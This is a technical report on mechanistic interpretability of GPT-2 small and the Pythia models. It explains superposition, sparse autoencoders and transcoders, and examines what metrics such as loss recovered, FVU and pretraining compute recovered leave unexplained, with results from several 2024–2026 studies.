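# What remains unexplained inside GPT-2, Pythia and other heavily studied language models

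## Explained and unexplained parts of GPT-2 and Pythia

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its weights and the numbers it computes along the way. Much of this work concerns language models, which predict the next word of a text. A large share of it concerns two families of fairly small models, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Researchers have found components that copy names from earlier in a sentence, directions inside the network that track apostrophes, and chains of components that together carry out a simple task, but nobody has a complete account of any of these models. This report uses "residue" to mean the part of a model's computation that a given explanation leaves out, as measured by a stated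 test. The size of the residue depends heavily on the test, and understanding the tests requires knowing roughly what is inside the models.

### The two families

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four GPT-2 models, with about 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) of 3,072 neurons, according to MosaicML, a company that reimplemented the design. The model therefore has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, few enough for a team to examine each one. OpenAI trained it on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from pages linked on Reddit, excluding Wikipedia. OpenAI never released this dataset, according to the model card hosted by Microsoft, so researchers who find something odd inside GPT-2 cannot search the original training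 text for its source.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built Pythia because they found no existing suite of models that combined public data, a known training history and a consistent design across sizes. They trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile (a public collection of English text) and once on a copy of it without near-duplicates, which gives 16 models. Each model saw about 300 billion tokens, and the order of the data was the same across sizes. The team published 154 checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training) for each model, while GPT-2 has one per model. Ten of the 154 are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are evenly spaced.

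The table gives the model shapes that matter most later in this report. The neuron totals are based on the usual ratio of four neurons for each dimension of the model's width.

| Model | Layers | Width | Attention heads | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 144 | 36,864 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 48 | 12,288 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 144 | 36,864 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 1,024 | 327,680 |
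| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5,120 | 1,440 | 737,280 |

Pythia-160M has the same shape as GPT-2 small, so researchers can compare two models that differ mainly in their training. Only 18.9 million of Pythia-70M's roughly 70 million parameters are outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

These models became standard objects of study partly because they are free and small, and partly because earlier work on them makes later work easier. Joseph Bloom published tools for decomposing GPT-2 small's activations at all twelve layers, and a public website, Neuronpedia, catalogues the results. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) could therefore run the whole study in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* on a laptop, with about ten minutes of computation for the main run. GPT-2 small is weak by current standards, but that makes the parts that remain unexplained more informative. It has only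 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons, so a method's failure to account for them can hardly be blamed on the model's size.

### Inside a transformer

Both families are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and carries that vector up through the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then in GPT-2

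$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Pythia differs slightly, in that the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work side by side from the same input. In either case the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have added, a point on which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis. Anyone can take such a sum apart and ask what each component contributed.

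Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position $t$, a head scores every position $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds to the stream at $t$:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V h_s .$$

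An attention head uses the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to determine which tokens it takes information from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ to determine what information it moves. The best-known example is the induction head. If a text contains the sequence A B C and later reaches A B again, an induction head gives high weight to the C that followed the earlier B, and so raises the probability of C as the next token.

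An MLP layer works on each token separately. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on one entry at a time. Each entry is a neuron. A row of $W_1$ determines what activates the neuron and a column of $W_2$ is the vector it adds to the stream. Because $\sigma$ treats the neurons one by one, a neuron is at least a plausible unit to interpret. The 768 coordinates of the residual stream are not even that, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

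After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The next-token loss, or cross-entropy loss, is the average of $-\log p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. Training lowers this average, and much of the later evidence comes from measuring how much it rises when researchers interfere with the model.

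### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons in GPT-2 small respond to one property of the text, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Giving each of the 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer a single label therefore wouldn't explain the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons that respond to only one property seem rare in large language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads can be polysemantic too.

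The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a variable that the model itself uses, and most of this work assumes that the model stores each feature as a direction in its activations (the vectors it holds at a given place for a given token). A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, if it can tolerate some interference between them. GPT-2 small is under considerable pressure to do this, because by its halfway point 18,432 neurons in six MLP layers have written into a stream of 768 dimensions.

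Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

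The pentagon arrangement works well only when its five features are rarely present together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature has the value 1 and the rest are absent, reading along a neighbouring direction gives 0.31 instead of 0, and reading along either of the other two gives −0.81. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes the other false reading too, but reduces the true value from 1 to 0.69. This method fails when several features are present together and their interference adds up. If each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, however, at most one of the five is present on about 92% of inputs.

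Superposition has been established in toy networks, but it is still a hypothesis that superposition makes GPT-2's neurons hard to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, citing work in which polysemantic neurons arose although there were enough neurons for every feature. Even without superposition, orthogonal features can make every neuron polysemantic if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

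### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Either way, the remedy is to look for better directions than the neuron axes. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Given an activation $h$, its encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}),$$

and its decoder computes the reconstruction

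$$\hat h = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction that the latent adds when it is active. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small have 24,576 latents for 768 dimensions, 32 times as many. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

averaged over many activations. The first term rewards accuracy. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the sum of the latents' values, which keeps most of them at zero. What one would really like to penalise is the number of active latents, but that count changes in jumps and so gives training no slope to follow. The substitute has a side effect, in that it also pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

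Two numbers summarise the result. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and a lower L0 means a sparser account. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2},$$

with $\bar h$ for the average activation. Zero is perfect, and a reconstruction that always returned the average would score one. Neither number means much alone. A "dictionary" that simply copied the 768 coordinates of the residual stream would have an FVU of zero and explain nothing, with an L0 of about 768.

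The latents are often far easier to interpret than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study of Pythia models, found one that activates almost only on apostrophes. But it skips some apostrophes, and two other latents respond to particular kinds, such as those in "we'll" and "don't". A person would probably have chosen different categories. Barez and colleagues also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents.

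An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model and is silent on how it got there. A transcoder addresses this by imitating an MLP layer. It has the same form as an SAE, but takes the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h^{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}},$$

with the error measured against $h^{\text{out}}$. Each latent then amounts to a small rule, that when a certain pattern is in the stream the layer adds a certain vector. In a cross-layer transcoder a latent can add to the outputs of all later MLP layers as well as its own, so that a feature which persists through the model needs only one latent. This takes one decoder for every pair of an earlier (or equal) and a later layer, 78 of them in a 12-layer model.

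### What counts as unexplained

Much of the best-known work on GPT-2 small starts from a task and looks for the components that perform it. The standard task is indirect object identification, in which the model must continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit is the set of components and connections that researchers claim is responsible for such a behaviour. They test the claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. Ablating everything outside the circuit measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour it can produce by itself.

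Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a system, describing the parts, and checking the descriptions. Each step can leave a different kind of gap in the explanation.

Reconstruction error is the difference between an activation and what the SAE or transcoder returns. Its size is measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). An error's size may not reflect its effect on the model's output, so researchers also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much its next-token loss increases. Two ways of scoring this are loss recovered and pretraining compute recovered.

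A circuit leaves unexplained the part of a task that the model can do but the circuit alone cannot. This gap is measured for one behaviour on one set of prompts. Even a circuit that fully matched the model at identifying indirect objects would not show what the same attention heads do on other English text.

Another measure of what remains unexplained is the set of neurons, heads and latents that nobody can describe. This is the most subjective measure, because it depends on who is describing them and what counts as a good description. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a feature can have a good description without the network using it. They also cite evidence that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

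A made-up layer with two neurons shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose the model tracks two independent features of equal variance, $f_1$ for "this text is French" and $f_2$ for "this text is computer code", and the neurons hold $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt2$. If the explanation is the two neurons themselves, the reconstruction error is zero and a circuit made of both reproduces everything the layer does, but neither neuron has a simple description because each responds to both French and code. If the explanation is instead a single latent that points along the French direction, its description is perfect, but its FVU is 0.5 because it misses all the variance due to code. This latent fully accounts for the model's choice of French words but doesn't explain any of its ability to close a bracket in a program.

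Real latents in GPT-2 small behave in much the same way. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the model 300 indirect-object prompts, of which it got 79.7% right, and searched the 24,576 latents at layer 8 for ones that separated failures from successes. The strongest had an automatic label about cryptographic keys. It was nearly inactive except on the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", and the model got 42 of those wrong. Removing the latent's contribution did not help, and accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. This counts against the obvious explanation, that a computer-security feature was disrupting the task, although other latents could have carried the same information. Why GPT-2 small fails when the object is "the keys" is still unexplained.

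## What the model loses when a reconstruction replaces its activations

To find out how much a model depends on what an SAE's reconstruction misses, researchers make the model run on the reconstruction:

1. Run the intact model on a set of texts and record its next-token loss.
2. Run it again on the same texts, but stop after a chosen layer and pass each token's residual stream vector through the SAE.
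3. Put the reconstructions where the original vectors were, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.
4. Record the loss again and subtract the first loss from the second.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced activations in the middle of GPT-2 small with reconstructions from an SAE with 3,072 latents, of which at most 64 could be active on any token. The model's loss on Wikipedia text rose from 3.96 to 4.04, which means the probability it gave to the actual next token fell by about 8% on a geometric average.

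The change in loss can hide some of the damage, because a reconstruction may help on some tokens and hurt on others. For this reason, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the substitution, which ignores which token came next. It is positive wherever the predictions differ, so gains and losses cannot cancel.

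### Loss recovered

It is hard to tell from the number alone whether 0.08 is a large increase. The usual answer is to compare it with the damage from destroying the layer altogether. Researchers set the whole residual stream to zero at that point, measure the loss, and compute

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

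A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as badly as zeros scores nothing.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE has a loss of 3, and the model with the layer zeroed has a loss of 13. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, even though the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%.

The score is high because the baseline is so bad. Zeroing the residual stream removes all information about the text, so the later layers produce the same prediction everywhere. The resulting loss of 13 is worse than the 10.8 that a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens would give. On this scale, a model that predicted tokens only from how common each one is, and had a loss of 7, would score 55%. If researchers used that model as the baseline instead of zeros, the same SAE's score would drop from 91% to 80%.

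The numbers for GPT-2 small are close to those in the example. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) found in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* that Bloom's SAE at layer 6 raises the loss by 0.142 and has a loss recovered of 98.6%. The two figures imply that zeroing the activations would raise the loss by about 10, so an SAE can add 0.1 to the loss and lower the loss recovered by only one percentage point.

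### Pretraining compute recovered

The same increase in loss is more serious when the starting loss is lower. Early in training, a language model's loss drops quickly as it learns common words and simple grammar. Later reductions are small and take far more computation, but they account for much of the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes much more training than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0. A large model could also lose most of its internal mechanisms and still predict the many easy tokens well, so its average loss would change little.

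Pretraining compute recovered addresses this by asking how much training would have produced a model as good as the damaged one. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by $s$ near the model's own size, then an SAE that raises the loss by $\Delta$ recovers a share of roughly

$$r \approx 10^{-\Delta/s}.$$

When $\Delta$ equals $s$, the SAE has cancelled the benefit of nine tenths of the compute.

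The two measures can give very different results for the same SAE, as Gao and colleagues showed in 2024. They inserted an SAE with 16 million latents at one layer of GPT-4. Loss recovered was 98.2%, but GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place was that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. If zeroing GPT-4's residual stream raises the loss about as much as it does in GPT-2 small, the missing 1.8% is an increase of only about 0.18.

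The measure requires a reliable curve of loss against compute. Few outsiders have one for a commercial model, so many groups report only the change in loss. The measure also compares a model with an SAE inside it to an undertrained model, but the model with the SAE may fail in ways that no undertrained model does.

Pythia offers a rough curve of loss against training compute, because all the Pythia models trained on about the same number of tokens, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size. Delisle and Tan measured the losses of several sizes on the same Wikipedia passages. Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 2.97 intact and 3.20 with an SAE at its middle layer. That is slightly worse than the 3.19 of the intact Pythia-1.4B, which has about a fifth of the parameters and trained with about a fifth of the compute. The smaller models lost less by this standard. Pythia-160M with its SAE had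 a loss of 4.11, still well below the 4.54 of the intact Pythia-70M. These SAEs were small, with four latents per dimension of the stream, and trained on only five million tokens, so larger ones would probably do better.

### Scores on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M

Yin and colleagues set out to improve public SAEs and measured each one before and after the same upgrade. An ordinary SAE applies a fixed function to its latents, such as ReLU or TopK. Another common choice, JumpReLU, sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. Their rational SAE replaces the fixed function with a ratio of two polynomials with trainable coefficients, which adds 20 parameters. They copied the weights of an existing SAE, chose coefficients that imitated its original function, then trained everything further while holding L0 at its old value.

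The table gives results for SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The Pythia SAEs come from SAEBench, a public benchmark with matched SAEs of several kinds.

| Model | Original SAE | Latents | L0 | Increase in loss | Loss recovered | Increase in loss after upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Bloom, ReLU | 24,576 | 51 | 0.142 | 98.6% | 0.101 |
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI, TopK | 32,768 | 32 | 0.114 | 98.9% | 0.096 |
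| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 4,096 | 122 | 0.404 | 94.5% | 0.187 |
| Pythia-160M | JumpReLU | 4,096 | 155 | 0.116 | 98.4% | 0.116 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 4,096 | 160 | 0.125 | 98.3% | 0.105 |
| Pythia-160M | JumpReLU | 16,384 | 314 | 0.036 | 99.5% | 0.035 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 4,096 | 640 | 0.010 | 99.9% | 0.007 |

The best scores come from the least useful SAEs. Pythia-160M's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so an SAE with 640 active latents per token barely simplifies it, and a score of 99.9% is little evidence of how much of the model anyone could explain with that SAE. At an L0 of about 155, which is still many latents to interpret for each token, the increase in loss is more than ten times as large.

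The upgrade cut the increase in loss from Bloom's SAE by 29%, though loss recovered rose only from 98.6% to 99.0%. Most of the benefit went to ReLU SAEs. During training, the rational function developed a small jump at zero, which offsets the penalty's tendency to push active latents too low. Yin and colleagues checked that the extra training alone did not explain the improvement. With the function frozen, the ReLU SAE in the third row improved only from 0.404 to 0.358, compared with 0.187 when the function was trainable.

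SAEs that already had a threshold gained much less. Across 51 SAEs for Pythia-160M, the upgrade improved the result in 116 of 153 comparisons of reconstruction error, change in loss and loss recovered. It tied in 26 and did worse in 11, all at an L0 of 40 or below. The better activation function thus fixed a known defect in one kind of SAE, and helped least reliably in the sparse range, where explanations are easiest to read.

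Reconstruction error and damage to the model usually increase together. When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of their SAEs for GPT-2 small, the change in the model's loss followed a smooth power law in the squared error. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than alternative types of SAE did, so errors of equal size can affect the later layers differently.

### Massive activations and the fraction of variance unexplained

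FVU has a separate problem caused by the activations themselves. In many transformers, a few coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations, on a few tokens. Early MLP layers produce these values, which mark tokens that many attention heads weight heavily regardless of content. In GPT-2 small, this happens mainly at the first token of a text.

These few tokens account for almost all the variance. Delisle and Tan computed the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, at the middle layer of each model. In GPT-2 small, it accounted for 96.9% of the variance. A reconstruction that got only this direction right and replaced everything else with an average would therefore have an FVU of 0.03, and someone could report it as explaining 97% of the variance.

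The FVU is a weighted average of the error along the main direction and the error elsewhere. If $w$ is the main direction's share of the variance,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs rebuild the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w}.$$

For GPT-2 small the ordinary FVU was 0.0044. Dividing by 0.0315, the share of variance outside a single direction, gives 0.141, so the SAE explained 99.6% of the total variance but 86% of the variance outside that direction. The next table has Delisle and Tan's results for GPT-2 small and four Pythia models, all with 64 active latents at the middle layer.

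| Model | Share of variance on main direction | FVU | FVU outside main direction | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |

The correction moves Pythia-70M from the worst FVU of the five to the best. Neither version of FVU predicts how the increase in loss varies across models. Pythia-1.4B, for example, has twice the corrected FVU of Pythia-70M but a much smaller increase in loss. The corrected FVU describes the reconstruction better, but it cannot replace the substitution experiment.

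The SAEs do capture much of the variance outside the main direction. Delisle and Tan compared them with a simple form of compression that keeps, for each token, the 64 largest principal components other than the first. On GPT-2 small, this compression left 36% of that variance unexplained, while the SAE left 14%.

The length of the test passages alone can change the ordinary FVU severalfold. Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for Pythia-160M with 32 active latents and found an FVU of 0.024 on 128-token passages and 0.119 on 2,049-token passages. First tokens have huge activations that are easy to reconstruct, and they make up a larger share of shorter passages. The corrected FVU changed little, from 0.194 to 0.178. Published FVUs for the same model are therefore comparable only if they were measured on passages of similar length.

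OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small avoid the problem by centring and rescaling each activation before encoding it, which removes the huge values. Measured on the rescaled activations at layer 8, the SAE with about 32,000 latents has an FVU of 0.177 and a corrected FVU of 0.182, and the one with about 128,000 latents has 0.146 and 0.151. Both keep 32 latents active, and quadrupling the total number of latents removed only about a sixth of the error. Leaving out the first token would also work for GPT-2 small, where it cuts the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, but not for Pythia-160M, where the share only drops from 92% to 88%.

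One remedy is to remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back exactly afterwards. This lowered the increase in loss for GPT-2 small from 0.081 to 0.074 and the corrected FVU from 0.141 to 0.137. The gains in Pythia were also modest. Massive activations had mostly hidden an existing error, and handling them properly removes very little of it.

Huge directions in the activations also affect which latents look important. Researchers often rank latents by how much the loss rises when they remove each one, then study the top of the list. Delisle and Tan trained the same GPT-2 small SAE from several random starting points and found that, on average, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no close counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 for 50 random latents. This happens because an SAE can build one huge direction out of many different sets of latents, whose unwanted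 parts cancel one another. Removing any latent in the set breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so each one seems vital. Giving the main direction its own separate path raised the share of the top 50 that recurred between runs from 5.5% to 73%.

### Similar reconstructions from different dictionaries

Even with massive activations set aside, two SAEs that reconstruct about equally well can lead to different accounts of the model. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, studied this with seven methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and on two vision models. They trained each version from three random starts at L0 values near 32, 64 and 128, using 500 million tokens of web text for the language models.

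Their own method drops the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes its latents in one pass, while theirs searches separately for the sparse combination of dictionary entries that best rebuilds each activation. To measure how much error the single pass adds, they built artificial activations from 3,072 known directions. A ReLU SAE found those directions almost exactly, yet its reconstructions explained only 66% of the variance. Recomputing the latents by search, with the dictionary fixed, raised this to 89%. For a TopK SAE, it rose from 81% to 92%. In both cases, more than half of the error came from the encoder and was not evidence of missing features. When the artificial data had 12,288 directions, however, both SAEs learned poor dictionaries, and the search barely helped.

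A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well while containing many near-duplicate entries. On Pythia-160M, one version of the search method produced a dictionary that explained 92% of the variance with about 108 active latents, but 3,191 of its 12,288 entries were near-copies of others. Adding a penalty on similar entries that are active together removed all the duplicates, and the variance explained was nearly the same, at 93%.

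Matching pursuit SAEs show a related trade-off. To reduce error, they choose latents one at a time, each to cover as much as possible of what the earlier choices left over. Averaged over the four models, they came close to the search method in how often separate runs learned the same directions, but did much worse on whether matching latents were active on the same inputs. They were also among the methods with the most duplicated entries. On GPT-2 small, Choi and colleagues also tested how well the single most informative latent separated the two classes in each of 113 tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The matching pursuit SAE scored 0.67, and the other six methods scored 0.74 or 0.75.

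### One layer at a time

All the losses above come from replacing the stream at a single layer. The earlier layers run on the true activations, so the SAE receives inputs like those it trained on, and the later layers run unchanged on the reconstruction. The experiment therefore tests whether the latents at one layer carry enough of the information that later layers need. A reconstruction can do well on this test even if the rest of the network is entirely unexplained.

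A fuller explanation would have to replace the activations at several layers at once, and the one-layer results do not determine how much that would raise the loss. If the increases added up, twelve replacements at 0.081 each would raise GPT-2 small's loss by about 1.0. The total could be smaller, because SAEs at neighbouring layers may drop some of the same information. It could also be larger, because every SAE after the first would receive activations that earlier replacements had already altered, and the errors could grow from layer to layer.

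Results from one layer also can't be assumed to hold at others. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan inserted SAEs at three depths. The loss was 3.25 with the SAE at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23, the last layer. Since the intact model is the same in each case, the SAE at layer 23 raised the loss by 0.44 more than the one at layer 12. That gap is several times larger than most of the differences between kinds of SAE at a single layer. Massive activations contributed almost nothing to this gap, because the main direction carried only 11% of the variance at layer 23.

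The average loss also doesn't show how the damage is distributed across tokens. An increase of 0.1 could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that nine tokens in ten were unaffected and the probability the model assigned to the tenth fell by almost two thirds.

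## What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error for each token is a vector, $e = h - \hat h$, with 768 entries in GPT-2 small. The rise in loss measures how much leaving out this vector worsens the model's predictions, but not what the vector contains. The error could be noise that doesn't affect the model's output, features that the dictionary was too small to include, or distortion that the SAE adds. A larger dictionary would recover missing features but might not reduce distortion.

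### Comparing the error with random changes

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether the error acts like noise. He ran GPT-2 small on about two million tokens and, one layer at a time, replaced each activation with its reconstruction from Bloom's SAE. He then repeated the test, replacing each activation with a random point exactly as far from it as the reconstruction had been. If only the size of the error mattered, both replacements would change the model's predictions by the same amount. The reconstructions changed them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and increased the loss two to four times as much.

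Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. SAEs tend to return vectors that are slightly too short, but correcting the length did not close the gap. Errors on neighbouring tokens might also reinforce one another, but when he replaced the activation of only one token, the reconstruction still did more than twice the damage. The gap varied widely between tokens and was unrelated to how common they were. Some reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point, and others were far worse.

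Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the gap in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* but questioned the comparison. A random direction in 768 dimensions is spread evenly over all of them, while real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Most of a random change therefore lies along directions in which real activations hardly vary, and later layers may barely respond to it. A fairer comparison would use random changes that resemble differences between real activations.

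They built two. For one, they took two real activations from other texts, subtracted one from the other, and moved the original activation along the result. For the other, they did the same with two artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution that had the covariance of the real activations. If activations are sums of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$, the difference between two of them is

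$$h_1 - h_2 \approx \sum_i \big(f_i(h_1) - f_i(h_2)\big)\, d_i ,$$

so the change consists of features, with the constant part of the activations cancelled out. They avoided the more obvious choice of moving from the original activation towards another one. That direction partly erases the original activation, and this alone disturbs the model more.

Against these baselines, the KL divergence from the SAE's error was generally no longer exceptional. It nearly matched them at layer 6 for SAEs with a wide range of L0 values, but the match was poorer at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. Later work sometimes cites this result as if the effect had vanished, which overstates their finding.

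The result changes how to interpret Gurnee's ratio. An SAE's error does about as much damage as a change of the same size made out of ordinary activation content, so the error probably lies largely in directions the model uses, rather than being noise in directions it ignores.

Errors can also be large but fairly harmless. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. These SAEs have large reconstruction errors, but when Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2 small's layer-6 activations along the error direction, the output changed little until the distance reached about 50. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82.

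### A scaling law with a constant term

If the error consisted only of missing features, a large enough dictionary would eliminate it. Gao and colleagues measured how the error falls as the dictionary grows. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 until the error stopped improving, and fitted a formula to the normalised error, which is the FVU measured on rescaled activations. With $n$ latents in total and $k$ active per token, the formula is

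$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k},$$

where $\alpha=-0.50$, $\beta_k=0.26$, $\beta_n=-0.017$, $\gamma=-0.042$, $\zeta=-1.32$ and $\eta=-0.085$. For a fixed $k$, the first term is a power law in $n$ and shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second term does not contain $n$ at all. The table gives the values that the formula implies.

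| Active latents $k$ | Total latents $n$ | Part that shrinks with $n$ | Constant part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 128 | 1 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 128 | 16 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At 32 active latents, halving the part of the error that shrinks as latents are added takes about 70 times as many latents. By 16 million latents, two thirds of the predicted error is constant. Doubling the number of active latents, $k$, lowers the constant by only about 6%. The 16-million rows are extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues lacked the resources to train their largest SAE to convergence and left it out of the fit.

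The constant surprised them because in principle it can't be a true limit. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation and rebuild each perfectly with a single active latent, though such a dictionary would explain nothing. The constant therefore describes the range of sizes they tried, in which adding latents no longer reduced part of the error. Its value also depends on the fit, and was 0.09 when they plotted error against training compute instead of dictionary size.

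"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that activations contain a mixture of more and less structured components, and that the least structured resemble random noise. It reports a test of the extreme case, in which SAEs were trained on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. The reconstruction error fell as the −0.04 power of the number of latents, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary would therefore remove under 3% of the error on noise and about a sixth on GPT-2 small. The error from a noise-like component would look constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes.

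The public GPT-2 SAEs fit this picture loosely. A −0.26 power law implies that quadrupling the number of latents should remove 30% of the error, but in Delisle and Tan's measurements of OpenAI's SAEs at layer 8, it removed only 18%. Either a constant of about 0.07 in the FVU or slightly worse training of the larger SAE would account for the shortfall, and two data points are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

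The activations of larger models seem harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that, within the GPT-4 family and at a fixed number of active latents, larger models needed more total latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error less.

### Predicting the error from the activation

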